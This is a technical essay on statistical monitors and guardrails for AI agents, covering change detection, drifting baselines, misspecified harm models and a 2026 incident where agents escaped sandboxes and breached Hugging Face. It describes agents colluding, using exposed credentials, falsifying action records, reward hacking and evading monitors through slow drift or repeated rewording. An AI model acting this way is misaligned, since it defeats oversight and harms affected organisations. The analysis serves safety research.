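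They also repeated the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs on each of two models and in none on the third, while their own test raised one false alarm on one model and none on the other two. This is weak evidence that repeated testing inflates the false-alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. Li's streams show the inflation much more clearly.

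The tolerance ε is difficult to set. For the models without safety training, the estimated distance kept rising as the network received more data, up to the full set of prompts. An auditor who measures an acceptable change with too little data will set ε too low, and the test may then report that change more than 5% of the time.

The audit can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger. And it requires a scoring function, but nobody has a reliable one for behaviour such as deception.

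### Rare harm and frequent flags

If harmful actions are rare, most flags are wrong even when the classifier is good. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct. The same problem arises when a monitor flags whole runs instead of single actions. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard flagged 75% of safe driving runs. If one run in a hundred were unsafe, at most 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

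A test on the stream spares people from checking thousands of harmless actions because it doesn't treat each flag as an alarm. But flags on harmless actions still make an increase in harmful ones hard to detect. If harmful actions became ten times as common, the rate of flags would rise only from 1.01% to 1.10%. A likelihood-ratio test designed for exactly this change would need about 120,000 actions for the ratio to reach 100, and about 120 of those actions would be harmful. The rate of flags would reach 3% only if about one action in 50 were harmful.

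A lower false-positive rate helps far more than higher sensitivity. If the classifier flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, half of its flags would be correct.

### When the change comes late

The test with 1% and 3% works best if the agent has changed from the start. If the agent first behaves as approved for 1,000 actions, the evidence typically falls to about 0.0001. After the change, the evidence has to rise from that low value, so an alarm takes about 1,050 actions instead of 350.

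Statisticians solve this by starting a new test at every action and adding up the evidence from all of them. If M is the sum and L is the multiplier for the latest action (3 or 0.98), the update is

M_new = (1 + M_old) × L

The test that starts at the moment of the change has not been lowered by the actions before it. But the sum grows by 1 per action on average even when nothing has changed, so a threshold of 100 now ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 actions. To make it at least 10,000, the company has to raise the threshold to 10,000, and detecting a rate of 3% then takes up to about 700 actions.

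*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to text and images from a single system, with no approved version running alongside it. The monitor learns from past observations what may have changed, and compares each new observation with a sample from before the change. The proof holds only in the limit of very large samples, but in the paper's experiments 30 observations were enough to control false alarms.

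One of these experiments used an AI scribe deployed at the University of California, San Francisco, to draft clinical notes. The data came from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department, and included the doctors' corrections. Monitors with a learned measure detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed one. The scribe only writes drafts, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works on an agent that uses tools.

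*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) applies Bayes' rule to the same problem. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the current run either ends, with a probability called the hazard, or grows by one. The algorithm then reweights each run length according to how well the data since the start of that run predicted the new observation. It doesn't need to know the new rate of flags beforehand, because it estimates the rate separately for each run length.

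When both rates are known and there is only one change, the odds that it has happened are, by Bayes' rule, about the hazard times the sum M. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a change therefore reaches one half when M is about 10,000.

The run lengths also show when the change probably happened, so the company knows which part of the logs to read. But the algorithm has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, because its probabilities depend on the assumed hazard and priors. After a change, it also treats the new behaviour as the current run and measures later changes against it. This suits a robot that must adapt when someone closes a door, which is one of the uses Adams and MacKay have in mind, but a monitor has to keep comparing the agent with the behaviour the company approved.

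### A new task or a new judge

A detected change may be an improvement. In another of Richter and colleagues' experiments, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a multilingual model in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts, because the multilingual model translated much better. Similarly, after the scribe's update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content.

A detected change may not come from the agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, including prompts, tools and retrieved documents. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of the file agent's actions in ordinary folders and 5% in archives. If the share of archive work rises from 11% to 56%, the overall rate rises from 1% to 3%, even though the agent behaves as before in each kind of folder.

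The company can avoid this false alarm by running a separate test for each kind of task. Separate tests can also detect changes that an overall average hides. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor with a test for each topic did. Each test needs a higher threshold, though, to keep the total false-alarm rate the same. Richter and colleagues rule out a change of task by giving both models the same prompts, but their test may then miss behaviour that occurs only on new tasks.

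The scoring function, or judge, can change too, especially if it is a language model whose provider updates it without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of "anchors", which are old items with human ratings, at regular intervals. The monitored system cannot affect these scores, so a change in them indicates that the judge has changed. If the test on the system raises an alarm first, the monitor waits for a set number of items to see whether the anchor scores also change.

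Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors, one re-scored after every five items, and a wait of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. With too few anchors, the diagnosis can be wrong more often than right. In a test that artificially changed the judge and used 50 anchors, with one re-scored every 20 items, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, although the system had not changed.

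### Drift that the baseline absorbs

Some agents are supposed to change as they learn, so a fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchange information while the correct answers to some questions change. Their monitor raises an alarm when a summary of the group's behaviour is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. As the agents learned, the monitor raised repeated false alarms when the reference period was fixed, but few when the period always covered the latest 200 steps.

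But the monitor with the moving baseline also largely missed a gradual attack. One agent began replacing its real answers with a set phrase, eventually up to 75% of the time. The monitor clearly detected this change when it took place over 10 steps, but when it was spread over 800, the baseline moved with it and the agent's behaviour stayed mostly within the limits. The slow attack also left the other agents less accurate than the fast one did. Helm and colleagues prove that even a sudden change becomes undetectable once the reference period contains only data from after it.

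Suppose the file agent's rate of flagged actions rises from the approved 1% by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 actions. A monitor that compares each thousand actions with the previous thousand will count about ten flags, then eleven, then twelve, and each increase will be too small to justify an alarm. A test that always compares the agent with the approved 1% can detect the rise. By the time the rate reaches 3%, after 20,000 actions, the classifier has flagged about 390 actions, rather than the 200 expected at 1%. Even the simplest test, which starts only once and raises an alarm when its evidence reaches 100, will usually have raised the alarm by then.

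Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every attacker. Their proof covers only moving baselines, and it assumes that normal behaviour doesn't drift, which was false even in their simulation. A company can still keep the fixed baseline and have a person examine the flagged actions after each alarm. If the change is harmless, that person can approve a new baseline, but should compare it with the original, not just the latest one. Otherwise a series of small approvals would let the rate climb from 1% to 3%, just as the moving baseline did.

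## When the environment contains what the model left out

Every guardrail and monitor described so far works with a fixed list of theories, variables or command types. Such a list may cover a kitchen or a set of storage folders, but an agent with a terminal and an internet connection uses services that other people keep changing, and it may run alongside programs its designers never considered. Mirto and colleagues note that classical software testing confines a program to stable conditions, while an agent's behaviour depends on external services, changing data and how people respond. A model of the permitted region can therefore give a precise but wrong risk estimate because it omits something that affects the risk.

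### The theory that warned of harm

The harm bound assumes that the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues point out that if it isn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy (KL divergence) from the truth. Relative entropy averages over all observations, most of which have nothing to do with harm.

Suppose an action really causes harm with probability 0.2. Theory A puts the probability at 0.001 and theory B at 0.3. Both are wrong, but B would make a guardrail block the action at C = 0.1. However, A predicts ordinary events, such as file sizes and response times, slightly better, by an average of 0.01 nats per observation. After 1,000 ordinary observations, that adds up to 10 nats, so the evidence favours A by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

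The table applies both rules from the harm bound, with equal priors and α = 0.02. This α would be small enough for a 95% guarantee if one of the theories were true.

| Ordinary observations | Odds of A over B | Rule with α | Independent-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Block | Block |
| 200 | 7 | Block | Block |
| 400 | 55 | Allow | Block |
| 600 | 403 | Allow | Allow |
| 1,000 | 22,026 | Allow | Allow |

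More data makes both rules less cautious here, although none of it concerns the dangerous action. The lower bound on the posterior doesn't help, because it applies only to the true theory, and both theories are false, although B is the more useful one.

Two harmful outcomes would be enough to correct the mistake, because each is 300 times as probable under B as under A, and together they would outweigh the 1,000 ordinary observations. A company can accept two such outcomes if the harm is a lost file, but not if a single one would be a catastrophe.

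B loses because each theory is judged as a whole, so B's weaker account of file sizes counts against its account of harm. A theory that combined A's account of ordinary events with B's account of harm would fit the ordinary data as well as A does, so no amount of such data could eliminate it. Bounds based on partial explanations, which Bengio and colleagues hope to derive, might keep B's account of harm under consideration, but someone would still have to think of that account first.

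### New conditions and new commands

A model can leave out a variable and still estimate average risk correctly, as long as that variable's distribution stays the same. Suppose that one backup in 100 is on the same volume as the live data and disappears with it, and that all other backups work. A model with no variable for the backup's location correctly estimates the average risk of deleting a file with a backup at 0.01. The company then moves to a cheaper provider, which keeps half of all backups on the live volume. The risk rises to 0.5, but the model's estimate stays at 0.01. Unlike the household monitor's states, which were inadequate from the start, this estimate was right until the company changed provider. A test for changes in the loss rate would eventually raise an alarm, but only after some losses.

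New kinds of action cause a different problem because the model has no entry for them. Suppose the provider introduces an "archive" command that moves a file to slower storage and erases it after 30 days. The only action in the model is deletion, so it treats archiving as leaving the file alone and assigns it no risk. A cautious guardrail would block any unrecognised command or refer it to a person. But if 2% of an agent's actions are missing from the model, only 13% of tasks with 100 actions would finish without an interruption.

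### Looking for a mistake in the guardrail

A guardrail's error rate on ordinary proposals is a poor predictor of its error rate on proposals that an agent has selected because they pass it. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open.

Suppose a risk estimator wrongly approves one in 1,000 versions of a harmful action, and that its errors are independent. An agent that proposes one version has a 0.1% chance of approval, but an agent that keeps rewording the proposal until something passes has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. If developers train the agent with the guardrail in place and reward it for finishing tasks, it may learn to propose a version that passes on the first attempt.

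Scorers that check whether an agent has done its task have the same weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package during training. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and earned a high reward. In its reasoning, it had briefly questioned whether this was allowed. Such attempts became more frequent over the training run, which reinforced them.

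A guardrail can limit the search by treating rejected proposals as evidence. If it stops a run after ten rejections, the chance that a harmful version passes falls to about 1%. But this limit applies to each agent separately. If 700 agents have ten attempts each and share their results, the chance that at least one finds a loophole is 99.9%. The limit has to apply to the whole group, so the guardrail has to detect that the agents are working together.

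### What an adaptive agent must have learned

Some of these problems would be smaller if capable AI systems learned the causal structure of their surroundings by themselves. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must learn this structure if it makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment. Anyone who knows all of the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal model of the environment from them.

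An example with invented figures shows how. An agent decides whether to insure a disk. Insurance costs 1 and an uninsured failure costs 10, so the agent should buy insurance when the probability of failure exceeds 0.1. We tell the agent that somebody will destroy the disk with probability q, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the agent starts buying insurance at q = 0.05, the ordinary probability of failure p must satisfy

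0.05 + 0.95 × p = 0.1

which gives p = 0.053. We can also tell the agent that somebody has heated the room. If the switching point moves, heat affects the disk. If the failing disk was what heated the room, heating the room from outside would make no difference to an agent that decides well. Richens and Everitt's proof likewise finds the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches, and calculates the model's structure and probabilities from them.

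The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent decides optimally after every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing its value or swapping yes and no.
- The agent knows which change has taken place.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility.
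- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.

The result then holds for almost all environments, except for finely tuned ones in which a variable's effects cancel out. A second theorem covers agents that are not quite optimal. If an agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy) is small, the reconstructed model is approximately right, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. The model may then lack weak causal links. A third theorem is the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies.

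The theorem also means that a system cannot adapt to every such change if its training data doesn't determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that has learned exactly how often each label occurs with each set of features. The classifier cannot tell from these frequencies whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, and it would need to know this to adapt to an intervention on either. As with the storage logs, more observations of the same kind cannot determine the direction.

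Some critics argue that causal definitions of harm are impractical because causal models are so hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one, and that engineers could extract it. But their theorem guarantees only the part of the model that affects the agent's own utility, which may not cover everything a guardrail needs. If an agent is rewarded only for freeing up storage space, backups don't affect its utility, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned anything about them. The reply is stronger for a system whose task is to predict harm.

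The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the set of variables, which Richens and Everitt say are not naturally represented as interventions. An agent that adapts perfectly to a hot room may be unable to handle a new archive command.

The 2024 theorem excludes agents whose actions change their environment, but later results cover them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from the behaviour of agents that can achieve many different goals. An agent that only optimises its next step need not have learned these probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. One of its bounds implies that if the test goals involve 10,000 attempts at an action and the agent's average regret is 2%, the recovered probabilities are off by at most about 0.05 on average, though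 the error for one rare and dangerous transition could be much larger.

Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of this kind does not in general determine counterfactuals. It could give the survival rates for the two drugs in the earlier example, but not the number of patients who died from each drug and would otherwise have lived. His recovery result assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change over time. He notes that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

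### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

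Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

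None of the methods described so far was guarding these agents, but we can use the incident to list what a model written in June would have had to represent.

| What the agents did | What the model would have needed |
|---|---|
| Left each other messages on an internal service for installing software | Runs that influence one another through any service that stores what agents write |
| Reached the internet through the same service | A route through a program that has more access than the agent |
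| Used login credentials that strangers had exposed online | Permissions that grow during a run |
| Worked on other agents' projects | Goals that spread from one agent to another |
| Altered the record of some of their actions | A trace that may be false |

The messages matter most for estimating risk. If each isolated agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, one agent in 10,000 would escape on average. But if that agent can post its method where others will read it, hundreds may follow. A model that treats the runs as independent would then get the number of escapes badly wrong, even if the 1 in 10,000 estimate was exactly right. The upper limit for leaks holds under any correlation, but across thousands of runs it would soon be too high to be useful.

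Whether an agent took part in the attack also depended on the other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 20% of the agents on the message board were working on the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90%. A monitor trained on recordings of single agents would have had no data on how agents influence each other.

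False records are a problem for every monitor that reads a trace. Wijk and colleagues found altered records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small tests, though they could not rule out subtler cases.

### Motives that the score does not explain

Many of the tasks were impossible or nearly impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed legitimately kept looking for other ways, and some of their strategies became riskier the longer they reasoned.

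The agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that OpenAI's scorer would check both that the flag was correct and that they had obtained it through the intended flaw. The second check would have been a path-specific rule. Many agents had already worked out the flag by another route, so they looked for ways to make their success appear legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked.

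But OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check the route. The agents could have submitted the flags they had, and the attack didn't raise their scores. A monitor that calculated what would raise their real score would therefore have predicted that they would stop. To predict the attack, it would have needed a model of what the agents mistakenly believed.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". So a model that assigned every agent the same motive would have underestimated some agents' commitment to the group and overestimated others'.

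The two reports differ slightly on the main motive. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. Both rely on the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the motives are less certain than the number of messages.

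### Was it unforeseeable?

Others already knew about much of what was new to the people who responded in July. An agent had left the first message during training on 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A risk model could have included communication between agents by June. The specific software flaws were harder to anticipate because some were previously unknown.

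OpenAI also had monitors that might have worked without such a model. These monitors are language models that read other models' reasoning and flag misconduct, but OpenAI did not run them on the July evaluations. When OpenAI later applied its current monitoring system to the recorded runs, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about the guardrails on its public products.

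These tests were done in hindsight, and OpenAI says that during its investigation it improved the monitor's ability to detect the behaviour that had occurred. Its summary gives no false-alarm rate. Still, the result is plausible, because several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unauthorised. A monitor that reads such a sentence can raise an alarm even if it has no variable for the software service. This depends on agents continuing to reason openly. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions showed little interest in altering their reasoning.

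### Proofs about a model of the world

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a verifier checks a system against its specification within a world model. Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues call it an open question whether and how the research programme can be realised.

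Suppose engineers had proved that no agent in the sandbox could reach the internet, using a model in which the software service only delivers software. The proof would have been correct for that model, but the agents would still have got out because the model left out what else the service could do. OpenAI did test and validate the sandbox, though it doesn't report a formal proof.

A defender of the approach can reply that the engineers should have modelled the service's actual code, because an attempted proof would then have failed and exposed the flaws. This is a good reply for a small program, and since engineers choose what the sandbox contains, they can replace a large service with one that is simple enough to verify. But they can't simplify the customers, suppliers and employees who may receive an agent's emails, so proving that an email will harm no one would require a model of people.

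A proof can also succeed but establish the wrong thing if a language model mistranslated a requirement into the specification. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. They reviewed 38 studies and found no method that is reliable, complete and scalable, keeps its formal terms tied to the real world, and still lets agents do useful work. Formal proof is therefore more promising for containing an agent than for judging everything it might do in the outside world.

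### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, another uses the theories to answer questions, and both account for uncertainty. They also propose using the system as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's actions.

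The designers want to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. A forecast can influence the event it predicts, as when a published prediction affects an election, and a system could learn to exploit this. The designers therefore suggest asking what would happen in a world where the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect, and using a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world.

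The Hugging Face investigation shows why such a predictor would be valuable. Wijk and colleagues had to analyse the incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A monitor without goals would have no reason to protect other agents.

But a predictor without goals can still have incorrect theories. In the example with theories A and B, the exact posterior odds are already 22,000 to 1 in favour of A. More computing power, which Bengio and colleagues expect to make the system safer, would only bring it closer to those odds and to a risk estimate of 0.001.

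Scientist AI generates new theories, so it doesn't have to choose between A and B. It might find a theory that predicts ordinary events as well as A and harm as well as B. This ability is the proposal's main advantage over a fixed list of theories, but nothing in the data would prompt the search, because A has no visible failure for a new theory to explain until harm occurs. The system would have to look for dangerous theories deliberately and give them enough prior probability to affect its predictions.

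The 2025 proposal is a research plan, argued without equations. LawZero, an organisation Bengio founded, is pursuing it. The more recent guardrail from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would make the same error in this example, because it measures safety relative to the posterior.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the usual fallback when a model doesn't cover a situation. It helps if the person knows something that the model leaves out, and if there are few requests. If a company runs 10,000 agents that each ask for approval once a day, and a careful decision takes five minutes, it would need more than 100 people reviewing requests full-time.

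OpenAI now asks people to decide only when a monitor has raised an alarm. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the default, so the agent isn't allowed to continue just because staff are slow or unsure. In the July incident, the agents took more than a day to go from finding the credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers, so half an hour would have been fast enough. A harmful action that takes seconds would need an automatic stop, which OpenAI says it is working towards.

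Agents must also be able to tell who has the right to approve. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A guardrail that requires approval should therefore use a separate channel to check that the approval came from a person.

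### A range instead of a number

Some statisticians and philosophers would represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities, instead of a single one. A guardrail could then block an action whenever the top of the range exceeds C. Whether this helps depends on where the range comes from.

The simplest version uses many priors and updates each of them. In the example, the prior probability of theory B can range from 0.01 to 0.99. After 1,000 ordinary observations, the estimated probability of harm lies between 0.001 and 0.0023. This range is narrow but excludes the true value, 0.2. The priors differ only in how they divide probability between two false theories, so none of them allows for the possibility that both are false.

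Another version sets aside some probability for the case in which every theory in the set is wrong, and assumes the worst about that case. Setting aside 5% puts the top of the range at 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 ≈ 0.051, so the guardrail still allows the action at C = 0.1. Setting aside 20% puts the top at about 0.2, so the guardrail blocks the action, but it also blocks every other action, including reading a file, because the same 20% applies to all of them.

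The amount therefore has to vary with the action. It could be small for steps that the company can undo and the agent has taken many times, and large for irreversible steps or commands added last week. People have to set these amounts, because data can't determine amounts that concern what it doesn't contain. A company that sets them too high for new commands will go back to interrupting most tasks.
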